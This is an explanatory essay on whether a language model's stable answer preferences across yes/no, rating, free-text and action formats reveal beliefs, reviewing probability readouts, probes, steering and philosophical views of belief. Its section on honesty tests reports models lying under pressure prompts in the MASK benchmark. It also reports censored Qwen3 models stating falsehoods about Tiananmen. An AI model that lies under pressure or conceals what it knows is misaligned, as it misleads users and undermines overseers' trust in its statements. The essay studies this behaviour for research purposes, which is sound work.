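# Whether a Language Model's Answer Preferences Reveal Beliefs Independent of Answer Format

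## How a preference is read from a language model's answers

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. It writes a reply by repeatedly picking a piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Researchers often ask a model a question with a fixed set of answers and record which answer it favours, and it is often the same one each time. A model that is asked "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" a hundred times may correctly answer "no" every time. Machine-learning researchers and philosophers disagree about whether this shows that the model believes Sydney is not the capital, because the way a researcher asks the question can also make the answer consistent.

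An *answer preference* is a model's tendency, in a given context, to favour one answer in a specified set over the others. The *answer format* is the form in which a researcher requests or scores the reply, such as yes/no, a rating or a paragraph of free text.

### Token probabilities and sampled replies

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the model continues "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary reduced to four words. "All" gets a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. The software that runs the model can then always take the most probable token, which produces the same text on every run, or it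 can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities.

Most systems that sample also have a setting called temperature, written τ, which divides every score before the softmax step:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$. At τ = 1, "all" keeps its probability of .44. This rises to .59 at τ = 0.5 and .95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. The model and its scores are the same at every τ. Someone who sampled only at τ = 0.1 would see "all" almost every time and could mistake the effect of a low τ for a strong preference.

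A researcher can measure the preference without sampling by reading the model's probabilities directly. To classify a sentence as positive or negative, Jurafsky and Martin give the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". The same method works for the Sydney question. Suppose, with invented figures, that "No" has a probability of .60 and "Yes" .20, and that the remaining .20 goes to other openings such as "Actually" or "Canberra". Researchers usually discard the remainder and rescale the other two to sum to 1, which gives .75 for "No" and .25 for "Yes". These rescaled figures are the *finite-answer distribution*, and the words that count as giving each answer are its *verbalizers*. Rescaling hides how much probability the verbalizers covered, since .06 and .02 would also become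 .75 and .25. It also discards "Canberra", which here begins another way of saying no.

Much survey-style research on models uses the same procedure. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) requests the 20 most probable first tokens, keeps those that are valid option letters and rescales their probabilities. If an option is missing from the 20, it estimates that option's probability from the leftover probability. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, read ratings from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5. Where a model's provider did not release probabilities, they sampled ten replies at temperature 1 and counted the ratings.

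Counting a model's replies is often the only way to measure its preference. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI reasoning models of the o3 generation lists both token probabilities and temperature as unsupported. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) reports the same limits for the newer gpt-5.5. Counts from small samples are imprecise, however. A model that answers "no" nine times in ten will produce ten straight "no"s about a third of the time.

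When token probabilities and repeated sampling are both available and the answer is a single token, the two methods should roughly agree. According to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), token probabilities may approximate well how often each answer would appear over many identical queries. The methods can differ when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because each sampled answer depends on the reasoning in that reply, while first-token probabilities are read before any reasoning.

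### One question in six formats

The Sydney question can take at least six forms.

| Answer format | Request | Reply that amounts to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Answer yes or no. | "No" |
| Lettered options | Is Sydney the capital of Australia? (A) Yes (B) No | "B" |
| Rating scale | "Sydney is the capital of Australia." Rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). | 1 or 2 |
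| Numerical probability | How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that Sydney is the capital of Australia? | A number near 0 |
| Free text | Is Sydney the capital of Australia? (no instruction about form) | Any wording that denies it |
| Action | Book a flight to the capital of Australia. | A ticket to Canberra |

A person who knows the answer moves between these formats without noticing, but a model has to produce a different output for each. With lettered options, the relevant token is "B", which has no connection with Australia outside this prompt. The model may also have a *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list. With the rating scale, the model responds to a statement by agreeing or disagreeing instead of answering a question. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political leanings in models, warns that such scales may pick up acquiescence, a tendency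 to agree with any statement. In the Sydney example, acquiescence would push the model towards the wrong answer.

In the numerical format, the probability the model writes, say "2", is easy to confuse with the probability of the token "2" at that point. The token probability might be .4 or .9, and it measures only how likely the model is to write "2". Kraisingkorn and colleagues asked the same models whether a shopper would respond to an offer, and collected both written percentages and rescaled YES/NO token probabilities. The results depended on which measure they used.

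Free-text answers restrict the model least but take the researcher the most work, because someone has to interpret each reply. Samway and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, place free-text replies on a five-point scale from rejection to endorsement. When two people rated 100 of the same replies, they chose the same point for 56 per cent and came within one point of each other for 95 per cent. "Canberra is the capital" is easier to classify than a paragraph about human rights, but a preference read from free text always depends in part on who or what classifies the reply.

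A preference can be read from a model's actions without asking it the question, for example by having it book a flight to Australia's capital. A ticket to Canberra makes sense if the model has the right capital. A ticket to Sydney is harder to interpret, because the booking system may offer more flights there. Actions can also reveal more than statements do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a rational agent could hold the probabilities that a model states and still make the model's choices. If the choices track the facts more closely than those probabilities allow, the model acted on information that its stated probabilities leave out.

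### Belief, preference, opinion and commitment

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude people have when they take something to be the case, whether or not they have reflected on it or doubted it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). People believe propositions, which are what sentences express, so "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same belief. An answer preference instead ranks strings such as "yes", "no" and "B", and its definition doesn't require any link between "B" in one prompt and "Canberra" in another. Most of the difficulty in inferring beliefs from preferences comes from this difference.

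Beliefs also vary in strength. A *degree of belief* is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely someone thinks something is, and betting is a standard way to determine it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person who thinks a restaurant is three times more likely to be open than closed should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open. The .75 for "No" in the worked example is a share of the combined probability of two words, so reading it as confidence about a city takes further argument.

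A stated opinion is what a reply asserts. In people, assertion and belief often go together, but only in conditions that favour sincerity. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and wants to keep that opinion private. When a model writes "No, Sydney is not the capital", its stated opinion is clear whether or not the model believes it.

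*Semantic commitment* means being responsible for what an answer means. Someone who says that Canberra is Australia's capital has to accept that Sydney is not, reject the claim that the capital is a seaport, and defend the statement or withdraw it when somebody objects. People, too, can take on this commitment without believing the statement, as a press officer might.

### What can hold an answer steady

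A model may answer "no" to the yes/no question every time because it has learned which city is the capital. It may also favour a particular wording or position, such as "no" after questions of this form, or whichever option comes last.

An instruction or an assumed character can have the same effect. When Samway and colleagues told models to be a staunch defender of individual rights in one condition and of government authority in another, the models' verdicts on the same scenarios shifted substantially. Training can work like a standing instruction. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* studies Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. The models frequently produce falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so their most common answer is a poor guide to the information they hold.

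Finally, the format alone may make the answers steady. A *forced choice* makes the model pick one listed option, with no way to decline or qualify. A model could steadily answer "yes" to "Is Sydney a nicer city than Melbourne?" in this format, even if it would say in free text that it depends on taste.

Which of these explanations remain plausible depends on the kind of stability a researcher has measured. Stability across repeated samples is the easiest to obtain. A low temperature can produce it, and for a one-token answer it adds little to what the token probabilities already contain, so fifty matching replies are closer to one observation than to fifty. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) compares ratings from 50 repetitions of each question with ratings computed from next-token probabilities, and notes that the second method removes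 the need to repeat the question.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's preference becomes stable within a single response. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, they gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, simple arithmetic questions and had it write several lines before a final verdict. At each token they computed the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as continuations. The favoured answer usually stopped changing before the verdict appeared, and this happened with some wrong answers as well as right ones. They call this point commitment, but *stabilization* is a safer name because commitment implies being answerable for what one means, which is not involved here.

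Neither measurement varies the answer format, so neither can distinguish a belief from a habit. If the model has learned that Canberra is the capital, it should answer "no" on every repetition, and should perhaps settle on "no" early. A bias towards the word "no" predicts the same results. The predictions differ once the format changes. A belief about the capital should lead to "B" when "No" is option B, "A" when the options are swapped, a low rating, a number near zero and a plane ticket to Canberra. A bias towards the last option leads to "B" in both orders, so the two answers contradict each other, and it doesn't predict which ticket the model would choose. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies this reasoning by giving a model 16 differently framed requests about each case and checking whether a single number per case can predict all the replies.

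Stability across formats is thus the kind of stability that bears directly on belief, but it is not conclusive. A model told to play a badly informed tourist could consistently say "yes", agree with the statement and fly to Sydney without believing what its answers imply. Acquiescence could also bias yes/no answers and ratings in the same direction. Some inconsistency does not prove that a model lacks a belief either, since, as Smolin and Wilder point out, people also contradict themselves when the framing of a problem changes.

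### Why honesty tests need an answer

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to accept as true, so a tester must establish what a model believes before judging whether it lied. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty this way. Each of its 1,500 examples includes a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false, and most also include neutral questions meant to bring out its belief. For yes/no matters, the tester asks the main question three times. If the answers agree, the tester asks two related questions, and if those answers are also consistent, the model counts as having a belief. Another model reads all the replies, and a statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

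Suppose a tour operator's instructions push a model to call Sydney the capital, and the model complies. The model lied only if its "no" to the neutral prompt expressed a belief. If that "no" was a habit of wording, the test has recorded a difference between two prompts. MASK partly guards against this by checking that answers to related questions are consistent, but it does not systematically vary the answer format. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate over whether models truly believe things and define belief, for their purposes, by consistent answers in the absence of pressure. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its answers matched the test's results in 83.6 per cent of cases. This gives the test some support, although it compares one kind of reply with another.

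The scores depend on these decisions. Ren and colleagues tested ten models of early 2025 and reported lying rates from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. The best entries on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard have since passed 96 per cent on honesty, defined as the share of cases without a lie. A case in which the model shows no stable belief therefore counts as honest. Such cases and evasive replies together make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses, depending on the model.

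### Four views of the steady "no"

On the narrowest view, a stable preference shows only which of the researcher's answer wordings the model tends to favour. Interpretationists hold that a model has whatever beliefs best predict and make sense of its answers and decisions taken together. Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something as true and plays the right role in producing behaviour, so a model's answers may not reflect it. On the most demanding view, which requires semantic commitment, a model believes that Sydney is not Australia's capital only if it accepts what follows from that claim, rejects what contradicts it, and defends or withdraws it when challenged.

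## The view that a stable preference measures only the chosen answer wordings

On the narrowest view, a steady "no" to the Sydney question shows only how probable the word "no" is compared with "yes" after that prompt. Zhang and colleagues read their own results this way. They call their measure "a precise finite-answer measurement, not a verbalizer-free belief", because it cannot be calculated until someone chooses the words that count as each answer. They argue that this kind of number cannot establish that a model has a belief, though they do not deny that models have beliefs.

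### How word probabilities become a preference between answers

A verbalizer may be several tokens long, as "Verdict: yes" is. The probability of such a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Zhang and colleagues take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The score of a string $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is

$$S(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \text{text so far}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

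and $e^{S(y)}$ is the probability of the whole string. Where several strings count as the same answer, their probabilities add up:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{wordings of yes}} e^{S(y)}$$

Dividing $P(\text{yes})$ and $P(\text{no})$ by their total gives the finite-answer distribution. When there are only two answers, a single number carries the same information. This is the log-odds score:

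$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A positive δ means the model favours "yes", and a negative δ means it favours "no". The rescaled probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-\delta})$, so a δ of 0 is a tie and a δ of 2 means "yes" has a probability of about .88.

In an invented example, a model gives "yes" a probability of .30 and "no" .20. Then δ is log(.30/.20), or 0.41, and "yes" is the preferred answer, with a rescaled probability of .60. Now suppose "correct" also counts as yes and "incorrect" as no, with probabilities of .02 and .15. The totals become .32 for yes and .35 for no, so δ is −0.09 and no is the preferred answer. Only the list of wordings has changed between the two calculations, while the model and the prompt are the same.

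Counting every wording of each answer would solve this, but nobody can list them all. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the missing ones can matter. If the probability left over by the listed wordings is smaller than the gap between the two leading answers, the unlisted wordings cannot change the winner, even if all of them belong to the runner-up. In the example, "yes" and "no" leave .50 over and the gap is .10, so unlisted wordings could change the winner. In the earlier Sydney example, with .60 for "No" and .20 for "Yes", they could not, because the leftover .20 is smaller than the gap of .40.

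This check requires the probabilities before rescaling. If "yes" has probability .003 and "no" has .002, δ is still 0.41, though the model would almost certainly write something else.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Scoring the Wrong Question* with several Qwen3 models, including the one that Zhang and colleagues used. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice reading question and its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many out of a hundred readers would answer correctly, and permitted only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable next token was a letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers together had a median probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

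Rescaling these traces of probability still produced a forecast that looked ordinary. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader (played by the same model) would get right. They scored .493, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Guo and colleagues then began the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about". With this opening, the permitted numbers received most of the probability, and the score rose to .615.

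Comparing two answers can still be informative when their total probability is tiny. In a second test, Guo and colleagues compared "True" with "False" at a point where the model was about to write a letter instead. The two words together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability, but their rescaled probabilities helped to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, scoring .660 on one set of questions and .860 on another. This matters for Zhang and colleagues' experiment because they compute δ partway through the model's working. The model is then about to write the next line of arithmetic, so "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no" must both be improbable.

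### Earlier work on the effect of wording

Researchers knew well before 2026 that wording distorts answer probabilities. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described the problem in *Surface Form Competition*, where strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed amount of probability. One of their questions asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a sensible answer that is not on the list, and so give "whirlpool bath" less than "puddle". Holtzman and colleagues concluded that giving a string a probability is different from selecting the concept it stands for. They corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by the probability it has without the question, so that rare phrases no longer lose merely for being rare.

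In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured a model's leaning towards a word by removing the question's content. They gave GPT-3 two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50 per cent, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8 per cent. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input. This is equivalent to subtracting the empty input's δ, which here is 0.48. A correction of that size would change the invented preference of 0.41 for "yes" to −0.08, a slight preference for "no".

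How much these effects matter today depends on how the researcher asks the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples, competition between wordings could have changed at most 5 per cent of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. The effect is larger when the model scores full answer texts. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one small model on English text and another on the same text after translation into Spanish and back. Only the phrasing differed, but the first model scored 72.3 per cent on a set of school science questions and the second scored 70.0. The gap shrank to 0.1 points when the researchers scored every option by its most probable paraphrase. They found similar effects of phrasing in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

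Length also matters because every extra token lowers a summed score. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that raw scores can therefore favour short answers. Dividing by the number of characters removes that advantage, but the result is no longer the model's own probability. Zhang and colleagues keep the raw sum for this reason and accept that δ depends on the length of the chosen wordings.

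Changing the pair of answer words can affect a model's answers even when the question stays the same. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 80 questions about cause and effect, using four pairs of answers. The average probability of the correct answer was .19 with "Yes" and "No", .33 with "True" and "False", and .38 with both the Chinese equivalents and the letters A and B. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports a bigger effect in GPT-3.5, a much older model. Replacing "True or False" with "Yes or No" cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.7 to 49 per cent. When the prompt told the model to solve the problem first, the same change lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Writing out the working seems to make answers less sensitive to the choice of words, and the model in Zhang and colleagues'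 experiment always did so.

### When the preference settles

To time the point at which δ settles, Zhang and colleagues defined three quantities. *Answer onset* is the first token at which a simple program can find the answer in the text, for instance by matching the line "Verdict: yes". *Stabilization time* is the first token before onset at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which it never switches to the other answer. The *lead* is the number of tokens between them:

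$$\text{lead} = \tau_{\text{onset}} - \tau_{\text{stabilization}}$$

If δ first favours the verdict by the required margin at token 33 and continues to favour it until the verdict appears at token 43, the lead is 10 tokens.

Computing δ can reveal changes in the probabilities of the two verdicts from token to token, even when the final text is fixed. Stopping the model halfway and letting it finish would be simpler but uninformative here. The model always took its most probable token, so restarting it from any point in its own response would produce the same remaining text and the same verdict.

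The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 352 arithmetic problems in four versions. In the basic version, the model filled in a five-line template that ended with its verdict on whether the sum of four numbers was even. The second version changed the wording of the prompt and the labels on the lines. The third replaced "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". In the fourth, the question changed to whether the sum of the first two numbers was greater than the sum of the last two. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with stricter control of the output format.

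| Version | Problems | Mean answer onset (tokens) | Mean lead (tokens) | Mean lead in the stricter replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, basic | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, new prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative"/"negative" | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Comparison of two sums | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The preference settled before the verdict in every version. Raising the required margin from 2 to 8 shortened the mean leads, but they still ranged from 13.7 to 20.8 tokens, and three other small models also showed positive leads. The evidence for a lead is therefore strong, but its length is not a stable property of the model. Stricter formatting cut it by more than half in every version, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating any particular number of tokens as general. The means also overstate the typical lead. In the even-or-odd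 versions, the median was only 9 or 10 tokens, and a minority of long leads raised the mean.

### Wrong answers and early guesses

The model answered every even-or-odd problem correctly but got 10 of the 64 comparisons wrong. In 8 of those 10, δ settled on the wrong answer an average of 18.6 tokens before the verdict. Stabilization therefore predicts what the model will write, whether or not it is true. This alone is not evidence against belief, since people settle on false beliefs too. However, the preference for wrong answers was less firm. δ changed sides an average of 5.5 times before wrong answers and 0.7 times before correct ones, and its final margin was about half as large for wrong answers.

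The very start of the responses provides stronger support for the narrow view. Stabilization time can only be known once the whole response is available, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that works as the text appears. It stops as soon as δ reaches 2 in either direction, provided that up to three of the latest values agree on the answer, and predicts that answer. In the basic even-or-odd version, the rule stopped almost immediately, on average 42.9 tokens before an onset at token 43.1, and its prediction matched the eventual verdict 52 per cent of the time.

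At the first token, the model had written no arithmetic, but one answer already had a rescaled probability of at least .88. That answer matched the eventual answer about as often as a coin toss would. A preference for one of the two verdict strings explains δ at this token more simply than a degree of belief does, because reading δ as belief would mean that the model was highly confident about a sum it had not yet worked out.

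The comparison problems gave the opposite result. The rule again stopped almost at once, but its prediction matched the eventual verdict 95 per cent of the time. If the problems had a fair mix of both answers, δ must have depended on the numbers from the beginning, possibly because the rough sizes of four numbers are often enough to tell which pair is larger, whereas whether their sum is even depends on the last digit of each. The same formula, applied to the same model and pair of words, therefore seems to have measured a habit of wording in one task and a judgement about the problem in the other.

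### The line before the verdict

The published template for the even-or-odd task may explain part of the lead. The model writes two partial sums, then the total, then "even" or "odd" on the fourth line, and on the fifth it gives its verdict on whether the sum is even. By then it has already written the answer and only has to translate "even" into "yes". The version with the new prompt uses the same order.

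Zhang and colleagues do not measure how much of the lead this accounts for, so the following is an inference from the template. About four or five tokens separate "even" from "yes". The mean leads of 3.5 to 4.7 tokens in the stricter replication are close to what we would expect if δ settled when the fourth line appeared, assuming the replication kept the same order of lines. The median leads of 9 or 10 tokens in the main experiment start slightly earlier, roughly where the model finishes writing the total, and the last digit of the total already shows whether it is even.

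Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits this explanation. In the replication, they searched for rules that could predict the verdict while the model was still writing. The best rules for the even-or-odd versions applied only once the response was at least 65 to 75 per cent complete, and they predicted 97 to 100 per cent of the verdicts in new responses. The first rule had shown that δ was close to useless earlier in the main experiment's responses.

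If this is right, much of the typical lead on these problems is the time between writing an answer in one vocabulary and writing it in another. That delay is real, but it would be odd to call it a hidden decision made before the visible reasoning, because the model has already written the reasoning that settles the answer. The explanation does not account for the minority of long leads that raised the averages, and it fails for the comparison problems. There the median lead for correct answers was 36 tokens, nearly the whole response, so δ had usually settled before the model wrote either sum.

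Zhang and colleagues tested a related worry, that δ might only track how far the model has got through the template. They trained a small network to split the model's internal activations into two parts, one that predicts δ and one that predicts the position in the template. The split worked reasonably well, and it failed when they shuffled the data as a control, so δ measures more than position. But the test does not address the fourth line, because "even" and "odd" appear at the same position there and point to different verdicts. Removing that line, or measuring the lead from the point where the written text first settles the answer, would address it directly.

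### Whether different wordings draw on one state

The same study provides the main objection to the narrow view. Zhang and colleagues scored responses from the replication twice, once with the bare answer word, such as "yes", and once with the full closing line, such as "Verdict: yes". Correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from .994 to 1.000, although the scores could easily have diverged if δ measured only particular strings. A natural explanation is that both wordings express a single internal state that favours the answer.

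Correlation, however, measures whether two scores rise and fall together, and it stays the same if one is always higher by a fixed amount. Such a shift can change the winner, which depends on whether δ is above or below zero. The winner was the same under both scorings in only 89 per cent of cases with the new prompt, and in 92 per cent with "affirmative" and "negative". One would expect this pattern if both wordings reflected the same state but each also had its own bias. To determine the model's answer in a close case, a researcher would still have to choose between the two wordings.

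In the basic version, the two scorings also overlap, because the bare label and the closing line both contain the word "yes". Comparing them therefore tests much less than changing the answer format would.

Evidence from the model's internal activations is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small model that reads information from another model's activations, to predict δ. When they trained and tested it on the same version of the task, its predictions correlated with δ at about .93 to .96. When they trained it on two of the even-or-odd versions and tested it on the third, the correlation fell to .70 to .73 for the version with "affirmative" and "negative", and to .38 to .44 for the version with the new prompt. A probe trained on all three versions worked well on each.

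The new prompt disrupted the probe more than new answer words did, even though it kept the words "yes" and "no", so the probe does not just detect a trace of those words. But if the same activation pattern represented "yes" in every version, a probe trained on two versions should have worked on the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the versions share information about the answer but that the model encodes it differently in each.

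Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the objection firmer support in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*. They asked small open models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, and trained a probe to separate correct from incorrect proposals while the model was replying "Yes" or "No". When the model had to reply with a letter or a sentence instead, the probe scored on average within .009 of a probe trained on that format, on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

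The probe's score fell from .815 to .650 when the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", which changed the meaning of the reply. Jang and colleagues then compared the model's activations for the same proposal under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. After they removed those directions from the probe, its score under the negated question rose to .802, nearly the .805 of a probe trained on that question. The model seems to have kept much the same judgement about the proposal while the instructions changed how it had to express that judgement.

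This is hard to reconcile with a broad version of the narrow view, which holds that nothing lies behind the answer words that different formats could share. It is consistent with the version that Zhang and colleagues defend, which concerns only what a preference among chosen words measures. Under the negated question, the model's own replies scored .665 as a guide to whether the proposal was correct, lower than the corrected probe. A researcher who read the preference from those replies would have missed much of the judgement that the probe recovered.

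Another test is to change the supposed state and see whether the answer changes too. Zhang and colleagues steered the model by pushing its activations in the direction that their probe associated with one answer. At the strongest setting, δ moved the intended way in 68 per cent of cases, but by only 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6. The preferred answer flipped in 1.6 per cent of cases, and no final verdict changed in a small trial with full responses. Steering the individual network components that best predicted δ worked no better than steering components picked at random. The direction that predicts δ apparently does not control the answer, although a different or stronger intervention might have worked.

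Jang and colleagues had more success with their own probe. Steering along its direction made the reply that meant "correct" more likely in almost every combination of model and dataset, whether that reply was "Yes", "A" or "B". The effect was about one-fifth as strong when "B" meant "correct" as when "Yes" did. So a single internal direction can make different words more likely when they have the same meaning, but the size of the effect still depends on the format.

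Zhang and colleagues' results do not show how common such shared states are, because their main tasks and templates were too narrow. Every problem was arithmetic on four small numbers, with one correct answer and a fixed series of lines leading up to it. Once those lines are written out, any sensible pair of answer words should agree, since the model can read each answer off the same line. A question such as whether a government should ban a protest has no such line. High agreement between wordings on that kind of question would be much harder to explain without a shared state, but the experiment did not include any such questions.

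## The view that a belief is whatever best predicts answers and decisions

The narrow view considers one pair of answer words at a time, while interpretationists consider everything the model says and does. They treat a consistent "no" to the Sydney question as one piece of evidence. If the belief that Canberra is the capital makes the best sense of all the evidence, they say the model has that belief, whatever goes on inside it.

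### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The best-known interpretationists are the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Davidson started from the problem of understanding a speaker whose language nobody has translated. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, because each is evidence about the other. Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about both.

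Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Their definition, quoted by Smolin and Wilder, is that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The definition attributes beliefs and desires together because neither predicts actions alone. Booking a ticket to Canberra is evidence that a model believes Canberra is the capital only if the model wants to carry out the request. The definition does not specify how good the predictions have to be.

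Eric Schwitzgebel, another American philosopher, defends a related view called dispositionalism. On this view, believing that there is beer in the fridge means being disposed, for example, to go to the fridge when you want a beer, to say yes when somebody asks if there is any, and to be surprised if the fridge is empty. An octopus or a space alien could have the same belief with a completely different brain. Someone with only some of these dispositions is a borderline case. A model that says Canberra is Australia's capital but often books flights to Sydney is presumably one too. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as well as dispositions to behave. If the experiences are essential, a model could pass every behavioural test and still not clearly believe anything.

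Both views give researchers a reason to study behaviour before internal activations. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue for that order in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They consider current methods of matching activations to beliefs and desires too fragile to settle whether a model has any.

Many philosophers reject interpretationism because they think that behaving like a believer is not enough for belief. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers introduces the term *quasi-belief*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists use the same condition for belief itself, but Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. A researcher can therefore say that a model quasi-believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, and predict what it will do, without taking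 a side in the dispute.

The term "quasi-belief" is useful partly because it applies so easily, but that also limits what we can conclude from it. Chalmers accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the size of the flat. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that language models' quasi-beliefs are too unstable to be very useful, since an instruction to play a villain reverses them at once. Chalmers expects inconsistency in some areas but thinks that current models have a consistent core large enough for interpretation to work. Researchers can measure how large that core is and which subjects it covers.

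### Why good predictions are not enough

The most serious difficulty for interpretationism is that any behaviour fits some set of beliefs and desires, if the set is odd enough. Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital, then books a flight to Sydney when a user asks to go to the capital. The model may believe that Sydney is the capital and want to mislead people in conversation, or it may know that Canberra is the capital and want the user to see Sydney. If an interpreter may invent a new desire for each action, no record of behaviour can count against any belief.

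Khurram Yamin, Jingjing Tang and colleagues give an exact version of this problem in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. An agent could value only taking the action that it in fact takes in each situation. It would then always get what it wants without needing any beliefs about the world.

Wilder, who co-wrote both that study and the one with Smolin, replies in an essay that attributing beliefs is informative only when the interpreter starts from a standard of how a rational agent ought to behave. Wilder argues that a system can be perfectly predictable and have no beliefs. It has beliefs only if its behaviour can be predicted from beliefs that lead sensibly to actions.

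The researchers impose two restrictions. First, the agent's desires may depend on what it does and how things turn out, but not on the description of the case. For example, a doctor can want to treat people who are ill and spare people who are healthy, but cannot have a special desire to treat 70-year-old men with a high-school education. If the doctor treats those men more often, the interpreter must attribute this to a belief that they are more likely to be ill. Second, a stronger belief in an outcome must make the agent more inclined towards actions that suit that outcome.

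These rules exclude the agent that merely wants to do what it does, but they require a broad definition of belief. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observation could distinguish an agent with beliefs about illness from one whose preferences happen to track illness through the case description, and they call both cases belief. An interpretationist can accept this because, on that view, there is no further fact about whether the agent has beliefs. A critic who thinks there is such a fact will say that the researchers have built part of their conclusion into the definition.

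### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

Yamin and colleagues give a model a patient's details and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. They give it the same details in a separate conversation and ask for a diagnosis, so that the model cannot adjust one reply to match the other. They then test whether a nearly rational agent who believed the stated probability could make the same decisions as the model.

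A fully rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the action's average value weighted by the probability of each outcome. A nearly rational agent may choose with some randomness. Its probabilities of choosing each action, written $q_a$, are those that maximize

$$\sum_{a} q_a \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x)\,u(a,\theta) \;-\; C(q)$$

Here $x$ is the case description, $\theta$ is the true outcome, $P(\theta \mid x)$ is the agent's belief and $u(a,\theta)$ is how much the agent values action $a$ when the outcome is $\theta$. $C(q)$ is a penalty that can keep the agent from always choosing the best action. One common penalty turns the formula into softmax, with expected utilities in place of token scores. Another penalizes the agent for departing from its default behavior. The researchers do not need to know $u$ or $C$, because every agent of this kind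 must pass the same two tests.

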